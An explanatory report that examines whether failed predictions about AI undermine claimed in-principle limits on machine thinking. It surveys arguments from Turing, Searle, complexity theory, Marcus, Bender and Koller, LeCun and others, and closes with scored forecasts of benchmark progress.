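# Do failed predictions about AI count against limits in principle on machine thinking?

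## What does it mean to say that machines face a limit in principle?

A limit in principle is something that a kind of system can never do, however far its makers scale it up or refine it. People claimed such limits for machines before anyone had built an electronic computer. In the last few years, most of these claims have concerned language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The usual claim is that these programs match patterns they have picked up from text, and that no amount of this weak kind of cognition adds up to the strong kind (understanding, reasoning, or modelling the world). People have often named tasks that they said need the strong kind and that the programs would therefore never do. Machines have since done a fair number of those tasks, and many sceptics have replied that the tasks did not need the strong kind after all. Deciding whether that reply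 is an excuse or an honest correction requires looking carefully at what the sceptic originally claimed.

A limit in principle means that machines can never do something, not just that they can't do it yet. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches human general intelligence, is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. Roughly, they reason that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of anything as complex as a person in an environment, so faster hardware would make no difference.

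Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had no pretensions to originate anything. In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree agreed that the machines of the time did not seem able to think for themselves, but he left open whether a machine could do so in principle. Turing (1950) quotes both of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and sides with Hartree. He argues that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe that the Engine could think for itself, but was not evidence that it could not.

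### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again.

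This stage, pretraining, yields a system that continues text. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also have people compare answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and push the language model towards those. A more recent method is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), this kind of training has improved reasoning enough that researchers are now trying to move it into earlier stages.

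This work has produced "reasoning systems", which typically write out long intermediate working before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have improved most in mathematics, coding and science. The progress is uneven, though. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the same document, mentions that models which do well in complex settings still fail at things as simple as counting objects.

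Critics dismissed early language models as "autocomplete on steroids", as Melanie Mitchell recalls in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, while current ones often appear to understand. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that training a model to predict the next token doesn't mean it only predicts the next token. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, he points out, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, we can't infer what goes on inside a network just from the task that shaped it. This seems right, and it removes one quick argument for a limit, but it leaves open whether any particular model contains anything like reasoning.

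The systems called "language models" have also changed. Someone who said in 2020 that language models could never do something was looking at systems with little or no post-training. Whether the claim covers the systems of 2026 depends on whether the speaker meant "anything that predicts tokens" or "anything that learns only by predicting tokens", and people seldom say which.

### A forecast, a task claim and a divide claim

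Arguments about machine limits tend to run together statements that need quite different evidence to refute them:

- A dated forecast, such as "no language model will do X before 2030". One model doing X in 2029 refutes it.
- A task claim, such as "this kind of system cannot do X". It has no date, so a single success at any time refutes it, provided that the system really is of that kind and really did X.
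- A divide claim: weak and strong cognition differ in kind, so more of the first never becomes the second. A sceptic, in the sense used here, is someone who holds this about current machines and places them on the weak side. X does not appear in the claim at all.

In an invented example, a critic called Vera writes in 2020 that language models only match patterns. She argues that solving a cryptic crossword takes real understanding, because the setter disguises what each clue means. She concludes that no language model can solve one, and that certainly none will before 2030. In 2026 a model completes a dozen cryptic crosswords on the morning that newspapers first print them. Because the puzzles are new, Vera cannot attribute the result to contamination (the presence of test problems or their answers in the model's training data).

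Her forecast is now false, and so is her task claim. Her divide claim may still be true. The reasoning had this shape:

1. Language models have only weak cognition.
2. Cryptic crosswords require strong cognition.
3. So no language model can solve cryptic crosswords.
4. So no language model will solve them before 2030.

If statement 4 is false then so is 3, and if 3 is false then 1 and 2 cannot both be true, but logic alone doesn't settle which to reject. Vera can give up the divide, or she can keep it and say that cryptic crosswords never required understanding. She may now think that setters work from a small stock of conventions, which a program could learn as patterns, or she may have no reason beyond wanting to keep statement 1.

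Statement 2 is the linking assumption that a given task requires strong cognition, so that doing the task would demonstrate it. Philosophers of science call this kind of premise an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that a theory needs before it yields a prediction. The divide claim needs Statement 2 to yield any prediction about crosswords.

A forecast can also fail or come true for reasons that have little to do with a divide between kinds of cognition. Somebody with no view about such a divide might have said "not before 2030" because the hardware looked too expensive. If that forecast failed, it would be evidence about hardware prices. Or the puzzles might still be unsolved in 2030 because no developer had worked on them. Vera's forecast would then have come true, but it would give little support to the claim that there is a divide.

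### Where linking assumptions come from

Most linking assumptions begin as sensible beliefs about people. When a student answers well under close questioning, examiners conclude that the student understands the subject, and they are usually right. Turing compared his own test, a conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a human, to an oral examination, which shows whether someone has understood a thing or merely "learnt it parrot fashion". Such beliefs become doubtful when they are applied to machines. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers talk to journalists, gives the example that it is intuitively reasonable to think a human must understand in order to predict, but researchers disagree about whether a language model must.

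In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) distinguishes "shallow" thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic of any complexity, from "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Language models, in his view, are good only at shallow thinking. He argues that problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, call for deep thinking only in someone who has not already seen millions of broadly similar ones. A model has seen them, so its success at the Olympiad would not count against his view, although the same success by a teenager might show deep thinking. This position is coherent, and it means that the kind of thinking a task requires depends on who is doing it and what they have seen before.

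The same post also contains the other kinds of statement. Lunt forecasts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not outperform most coders or AI researchers, and that it will not tell novel funny jokes or produce important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident". He does not say how to recognise an accident, so a success might be hard to score. He also makes a task claim that rests on engineering. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, passes its input through 96 layers for each token, and each layer performs only a few operations. Lunt concludes that such a model cannot give the answer to a problem as its next token if the problem takes more steps than the layers can perform, unless it has memorised the answer. His example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach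 1. One could accept this claim and still reject the divide entirely, because a model that writes out its working runs through its layers again for every token it writes.

Lunt says in a footnote that he does not know whether shallow and deep thinking differ fundamentally, and that a practical difference is enough for his purposes. He expects that a different architecture could get past the obstacle. The limit he describes is therefore far narrower than the one Landgrebe and Smith assert, which applies to anything that runs an algorithm. If some new type of network succeeded, it could refute their claim without refuting his.

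### Searle's "weak AI" and "strong AI"

The words "weak" and "strong" have an older, different use in this area. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. He did not object to weak AI, but he denied that any program could be enough for a mind.

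Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. A reader who is told that a man's hamburger arrived burned and that he stormed out without paying infers that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could do the same. Searle asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with a rule book in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass in a story and questions, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand either.

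Searle's thought experiment assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so he rules out no task. A computer could do everything a person can do on a screen without refuting him. By contrast, weak and strong cognition, as this report uses the terms, are supposed to differ in what they let a system do, which is why people who believe in the divide have felt able to make predictions from it. A critic can hold both views, but the claim that a machine understands nothing, whatever it does, doesn't support the prediction that it will fail at a particular task. Anyone who makes that prediction needs a separate reason for it.

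### Turing's reply in 1950

Claims that machines face limits in principle are older than language models. Turing's paper, written when there were only a handful of electronic computers, has a section on what he called arguments from various disabilities. Someone making such an argument grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new. He also listed using words properly, and people are still arguing, more or less, about whether any machine has managed that.

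Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. The person concludes that any machine must be like this. Turing thought this was poor induction from a small and unrepresentative sample, like that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He added that many of the shortcomings came from the very small storage of most machines; until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits had been rare. On this account, saying that a machine could not behave in many different ways only meant that it could not store much, and people had mistaken a temporary limit for a permanent one.

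Turing's point about induction explains why people believe in such limits, but a belief reached by bad induction can still be true. Some claimed limits also don't rest on induction. Turing dealt separately with an objection based on a theorem that, for any given digital computer, there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. He accepted the theorem and replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of similar limits. An argument like Landgrebe and Smith's needs the same treatment, step by step, and pointing out that people used to underrate machines does not answer it. Turing also doubted that "the works and customs of mankind" were suitable material for induction, and this doubt applies equally to someone who reasons that machines will pass the next barrier because they have passed every one so far, since that person is generalising from the same material.

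Turing also noticed that describing a method a machine might use to do X makes little impression on a critic who says no machine could do X, because the method, being mechanical, strikes the critic as "really rather base". He suspected that many of these critics cared less about X than about whether the machine was conscious. Their response is an early example of what the following sections call reclassification, which means deciding, after a machine has done a task, that the task does not show strong cognition. The critic may be right to reclassify a task, because some methods really are base. For example, a machine that looks up a stored answer has not reasoned its way to it.

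Believers in machine intelligence have also made many failed predictions, so the same standard must apply to them as to sceptics. When a machine does something a sceptic said it could not do, how much should that lower our confidence that machines face a limit in principle? And when is the sceptic justified in reclassifying the task?

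## What limits have been claimed, and what does each rule out?

A machine's success counts against a limit only if the limit ruled that success out. The claim that "machines can never really think" may rule out a specific result, or nothing that anyone could observe, depending on the argument behind it. Some sceptics offer mathematical proofs. Others point to the design of neural networks, the text developers train them on, an ingredient of human thought they supposedly lack, or the nature of minds.

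Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts skeptical arguments by the obstacle they allege. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer to compute, or might take an infeasible amount of work. A network might be unable to represent it, or to learn it from a feasible amount of data. Or language might not be computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learning, including some that sound stronger. Longer training can help only if some setting of a network's weights would do the task, and the open question is then whether training can find that setting.

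### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a single pass through such a network can compute, assuming that the number of bits used for each number inside it grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. They showed that any problem such a transformer can solve can also be solved by a simple kind of circuit, whose gates count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a threshold. A signal passes through at most a fixed number of these gates, however long the input is. The class of problems that these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

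The circuit gets wider as the input gets longer, but never deeper, which is a handicap when each step depends on the one before. Suppose someone lists a series of swaps in a shell game with five cups and asks where the ball ends up. The obvious method takes one step per swap, so a long enough list requires more steps than a circuit of fixed depth can perform. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that there is no shortcut. Assuming similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal rule out exact solutions to systems of linear equations and to some planning problems. Parallelism lets developers train transformers on a huge scale, but they speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits on what it can compute.

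The paper also lists three caveats. The result concerns inputs that are "large enough", so a real model may still handle short cases. It is mainly about exact solutions. It also assumes that the network does not read its own earlier output, but a chatbot does this when it writes out its working.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written working lifts the restriction. In the shell game, a model can write down where the ball is after each swap and read that back before it deals with the next one. The text then serves as memory, and each pass has to handle only one swap. How much this helps depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write:

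- If the number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length (around 20 tokens for an input of a million), the model gains little. On standard conjectures it still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- If the number grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a device that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The shell game is a case of this.
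- If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the ones that an ordinary computer can solve in an amount of time that also grows as a fixed power.

This list relies on a proof that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens. The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and a small change to the usual design. It shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the number of passes may be far too large to run in practice. Even so, the one-pass theorem cannot support the claim that language models will never do a certain kind of reasoning, unless the claim is limited to models that answer without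 writing anything first. Lunt's point about the Collatz procedure was an informal version of the one-pass limit and applies only to the same models.

If a transformer trained on short shell games answered much longer ones perfectly in a single pass, the theorem would still hold. Merrill and Sabharwal propose treating such a result as a hint that the problem is easier than complexity theorists believe, so it would count against the conjecture. They identified that conjecture in advance, while most sceptics do not identify their linking assumptions beforehand.

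### A proof that nobody can learn human-like behaviour

A far more ambitious theorem comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The bar for success is also very low. Let A be the program that comes out of the learning, s a situation, B_s the set of things a person might do in s, and B the set of all possible behaviours. The program only has to satisfy

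Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score for random guessing. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things, a random guess looks human 1% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the complexity of situations, n, increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible in the same sense.

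The proof runs by contradiction:

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples of strings, each with the label 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which.
2. A theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this puzzle is intractable: the work that any method needs becomes astronomical as the strings get longer.
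3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on samples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, none does.
4. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts step 2. So Dr. Ingenia has no efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition may be a form of computation, so a human-like program could exist. But they argue from a theorem that no one can find one by learning with feasible resources. The claim covers every learning method, present and future, so it works as a limit in principle on learned systems. They apply it to language, reasoning and perception separately as well as to the whole mind. It therefore rules out a learned system that behaves even roughly like a person in any of these areas, across situations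 as complex as real ones. They call current systems "decoys", and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This is a fair inference if the theorem is sound, but otherwise it just explains away every success in advance.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the flaw in step 3. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and the method might fail on those. Human behaviour is highly structured. A model of how people play chess, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues treat it as significant that they consider only efficiently generated patterns. Guerzhoy answers that these still include many that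 nobody has shown to occur in human behaviour, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be irreversible.

He also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. If one replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, no step of the proof changes, and it concludes that nobody can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. Researchers trained a network to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would lead to the conclusion that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. On Guerzhoy's reading, the argument does establish that some easily computed patterns are not learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

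Guerzhoy leaves open whether the proof can be repaired, but expects difficulties. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would probably also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a learning method towards certain patterns, which can make an otherwise hopeless problem learnable. A proof could instead cover only some unlearnable subset of what people do, but someone would then have to show that the subset is interesting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this is hardly a limit on machine thinking. Guerzhoy also makes clear that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable. The theorem as it stands therefore gives little reason to change one's view either way.

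In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from our own existence. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so either such processes are tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This challenges the claim that no feasible physical process could lead to human-level language. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution did not work by sampling human behaviour.

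Older arguments from complexity have a similar gap between solving a problem in general and solving the cases that matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human thought requires solving the "frame problem", roughly, working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. As Guerzhoy notes, the exact problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims people always solve it exactly, so it's unclear why a machine would have to.

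### Rules with variables

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), published long before there were transformers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that much of human thought involves applying rules with variables. For example, an English speaker can form a regular past tense by adding "-ed" to any verb X, even one invented a moment ago. Marcus thought that the most popular networks of the time could not learn such a rule in its full generality. Those networks had very little built-in structure, and every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next.

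Suppose, for example, that a network has to copy binary numbers, and every number in its training data ends in 0. A person would soon guess the rule "copy X", apply it to every digit, and copy 1011 correctly. The network learns each position separately, so what its other output units have learned about copying does not transfer to the last one, which training has only ever pushed towards 0. Given 1011, the network will most likely answer 1010.

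Marcus stressed that a neural network can implement a rule with variables without appearing to, and after surveying 21 network models of the English past tense he concluded that the ones closest to implementing rules did best. His argument therefore rules out only a network that has no machinery for handling variables and still extends a rule freely to items unlike those in its training. A transformer that is good at grammar or algebra is not a counterexample, because it may have such machinery. Attention looks like a step in that direction, since it lets a transformer carry information from one position in a text to another, more or less regardless of what the information is. To refute the argument, someone would need to look inside a network that extends rules this way and show that it does this without such machinery.

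The book therefore already contains the best reply to anyone who cites it against today's models. Marcus seemed to set a stricter standard in 2019, when he complained that deep learning, the method behind all these networks, had no direct way to build a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. By his 2001 standard, it shouldn't matter whether the way is direct. If a network handles new sentences well, either it composes meanings indirectly or the task doesn't require composing them.

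A cruder claim about architecture is that language models are like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each short sequence occurred. Guerzhoy takes this comparison to be the point of "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021. For any fixed n, an n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary integers. If language models were the same kind of thing, they could not either. That is easy to check, and general, reliable addition of numbers too long to have been memorised would refute the comparison. Guerzhoy suggests that the comparison is arguably fair for a network early in training and becomes less fair as training continues.

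### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks that any system that writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token independently has probability e of making the answer wrong. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 1 in 23,000. If he is right, such a system will almost never give a long correct answer.

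The arithmetic is correct, but both of its assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a question gets many tokens wrong together. If one answer in 50 is half wrong and the other 49 contain no errors, the average error rate per token is still 1%, yet 98% of the answers are right. A model can also correct its errors, by rewriting a wrong line or by running its code and fixing what fails.

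The formula works if only tokens from which the model never recovers count as errors, because multiplying the chances of avoiding such an error at each token then gives the probability of a correct answer. But e is then a different and much smaller number that varies from token to token, and the argument includes no reason why better training could not keep reducing it. How quickly accuracy falls as answers get longer is therefore an empirical question.

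LeCun made a second argument in 2022. As Guerzhoy reads it, human-level language needs a model of the world, and language models have none. Mathematicians have shown that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could presumably represent a world model. Guerzhoy concludes that LeCun is really claiming that networks do not learn a world model from text alone.

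### The octopus and the telegraph cable

The best-known argument about training data is a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything above the water, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller say that language models trained only on text are in the octopus's position.

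The reasoning under the story is short:

1. A language model's training data contain only form, meaning the marks and their order.
2. Meaning is the link between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across, usually about something outside language.
3. Nothing in the form alone supplies this link.
4. So training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

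If understanding is defined as requiring more than form, a system that deals only with form fails to understand by definition, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that such a definition does not rule out success at any task that takes place entirely in language. A translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and consult it for every sentence, and it would still count as working without reference to meaning.

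Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be exposed if A asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered the objects involved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives a stronger version in which nobody ever notices the substitution, and maintains that the octopus's messages still have no meaning of their own. This version rules out no behaviour. The same story has therefore been used for both a definition that no text-only task could test and a prediction that one good answer could refute. The prediction follows from the definition only if one assumes that giving sensible advice about unfamiliar objects requires meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. If a text-only model gives such advice, that is evidence against the assumption, but not against the definition.

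The prediction and the definition also need different replies. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a teaching paper by Guerzhoy, sets out a lecture and a class activity that challenge the prediction. According to his summary elsewhere, the history of physics gives evidence about whether a learner with suitable inductive biases could learn to predict physical processes. Whether the signals in the cable are regular enough for the octopus to work out what lies behind them then depends on facts about our universe, which a definition of meaning cannot settle.

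Some philosophers dispute the definition, denying that meaning needs a causal link to the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus example is most persuasive to people who assume that a representation can be about something only through causal or informational links. The alternative is structural correspondence. A map can represent a city because the distances between marks on the paper match the distances between places, and perhaps the relations among a model's internal representations of words match the relations among things in a similar way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence of such a match. Researchers can map representations learned from text onto representations learned from images closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This makes step 3 harder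 to believe if meaning is a matter of structure, but someone who thinks meaning requires communicative intent can accept the finding without changing their view.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* says it justifies no strong prediction about models trained on images as well as text, or fine-tuned to give outputs other than text. The same paper describes researchers who cited Bender and Koller to motivate a new regularisation technique, a way of adjusting how a model trains. They mistook a limit in principle for an ordinary defect. Their model still learned from form alone, so the technique could not have helped if the argument was sound.

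### A missing core algorithm

Some people who take advanced AI very seriously think that language models will not lead to it, because human thought owes its generality to some algorithm that the models lack. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defined this camp, and placed himself in it, in his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. In June 2026 he added that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines keep getting stronger, with each new version of the program Stockfish easily beating the last, but will never take over the world. He meant that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and will therefore never become "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world.

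Byrnes declines to give his argument because he thinks that describing what the models lack could help someone build it, and he would rather that happened later. This position is consistent, but it leaves readers with only his prediction to assess. The prediction may also take a long time to test, since a language model that transformed the world would refute it but anything less might not. He did say that he considers reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, much more central to the brain than to the models of the time, where in his view it was just a fine-tuning step. Developers now use much more of it, so it's debatable whether his claim covers the newest systems. One commenter on the post distinguished three claims that the camp tends to treat as one, though different systems would refute each: that the present design will not reach general intelligence just by getting bigger,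 that no transformer trained on language will, and that no language model built as a transformer will.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment and holds a similar view, has described what would count against it. While writing software, an AI would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognise it, derive new theory, build further new concepts on that theory, and produce software that works about as well as a human programmer's. Models would have to do this kind of thing routinely, in most fields, without much tailoring by people.

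The person who had asked for the test objected that very few people could pass it. If the missing algorithm makes everyone's thinking general, it should also show in everyday thinking, and a much easier test should exist. Ruthenis also disliked the high bar, but thought the subject required it. The everyday evidence, such as how people seem to find their way around unfamiliar surroundings, was hard to verify and had not persuaded anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree.

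Another proponent suggested a seemingly cleaner experiment. Researchers would train a model on text with everything about angular momentum removed, then give it some examples and time to think, and test whether it could answer questions about the concept. The same person later called the example confused. It is unclear whether researchers would also have to remove the cross product. Modern textbooks use this operation to define angular momentum, but physicists had worked out the concept in detail well before mathematicians developed it. Ideas have long histories and leave traces in writing on other subjects, so it is hard to say in advance what would count as inventing one.

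The most direct reply is that no such algorithm exists. On this view, creative thinking is mostly combining concepts one already has, and the people who do it best are faster, have better concepts to work with and search among them more efficiently. Current models would then lack only a better sense of when their own work is poor and more persistence over long projects. They already have some of both, and more training on more varied tasks could supply the rest. If this reply is right, models should gradually get better at Ruthenis's test, whereas Ruthenis's view implies that they should keep failing it while improving at nearly everything else.

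### The Chinese room

Searle's argument doesn't rule out any behaviour, since the man with the rule book already gives perfect answers. The standard reply is that he is only one part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Critics respond that a second mind that understands Chinese might then exist in his head without his knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about this, and no test score could settle the question.

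The table sets out the main claims with what each one forbids.

| Claim | Observation it forbids | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer has a fixed ceiling in one pass (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Exact answers to shell games of every length, with no written working | An error in the proof; a success would instead cast doubt on the conjecture about shortcuts |
| Learning human-like behaviour is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | A learned system that comes roughly close to human behaviour across realistically complex situations | Such a system, under rigorous tests; the proof already has the gap that Guerzhoy found |
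| General rules need machinery for variables (Marcus, 2001) | A network without such machinery that applies a rule to items unlike its training data | Finding such a network and confirming from the inside that the machinery is absent |
| Language models are like n-gram models ("stochastic parrots", as Guerzhoy reads it) | Reliable addition of arbitrary integers | Correct sums of numbers too long to have been memorised |
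| Errors compound with length (LeCun) | Long answers that are usually right | Accuracy that does not fall exponentially as answers lengthen |
| Form alone cannot yield meaning (Bender and Koller's definition) | None in tasks that use only text | A better account of meaning |
| The octopus will give itself away (Bender and Koller's prediction) | Sensible answers from a text-only model about objects it has never perceived | Such answers to new questions |
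| Models lack a core algorithm (Ruthenis, Byrnes) | Routine invention of useful new theory in most fields (Ruthenis); a language model that transforms the world (Byrnes) | Either of these, each against its own author |
| No program is enough for a mind (Searle) | None | A philosophical argument |

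## How wrong have forecasts of AI ability been?

Few of the limits described so far come with a date for checking them. Since 2021, however, several groups have collected and scored forecasts of AI progress that state dates and probabilities. AI progressed faster than most of these forecasts predicted. The errors were largest in mathematics, while some later forecasts were close or a little too fast. But nearly all of the errors were about when machines would do something, so they are much weaker evidence about whether there is anything machines can never do.

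### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper describe the forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from contests for strong high school students and isn't multiple choice. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%. Bigger models did so little better that the benchmark's creators expected substantial progress to require better algorithms, not just scale.

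The forecasters Steinhardt recruited through the platform Hypermind expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecasts too high, so his own would have been even further off.

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model, which Google announced on the date the forecasts were for. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 13% would have been slightly too high, because the previous record was about 7%. Still, the forecasters were wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of this size, whatever the date. On a benchmark of images altered to fool the model, however, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

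In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports the results as 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. He was therefore a bit too optimistic about MATH and too pessimistic about MMLU, but neither result should have surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

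Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He guessed that about 11 percentage points of the year's gain on MATH came from a bigger model, more data and a better balance between the two, and about 8 more from fine-tuning the model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the correct answer. If this is roughly right, MATH's creators were partly right that scale would not be enough, even though progress came much sooner than almost anyone expected.

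### The 2022 tournament

The largest scored comparison of experts with other forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

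| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening. But the same general improvement in language models made all four more likely, so it is more accurate to treat the four errors as one large mistake about how fast language models would improve.

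The superforecasters were wrong partly because they had not kept up with the news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50% or was about to. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

The participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 these machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did no better than either of two very simple rules, assuming no change and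 assuming the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Continuing the trend would not have helped anyone forecast MATH scores in 2021, when the trend was nearly flat.

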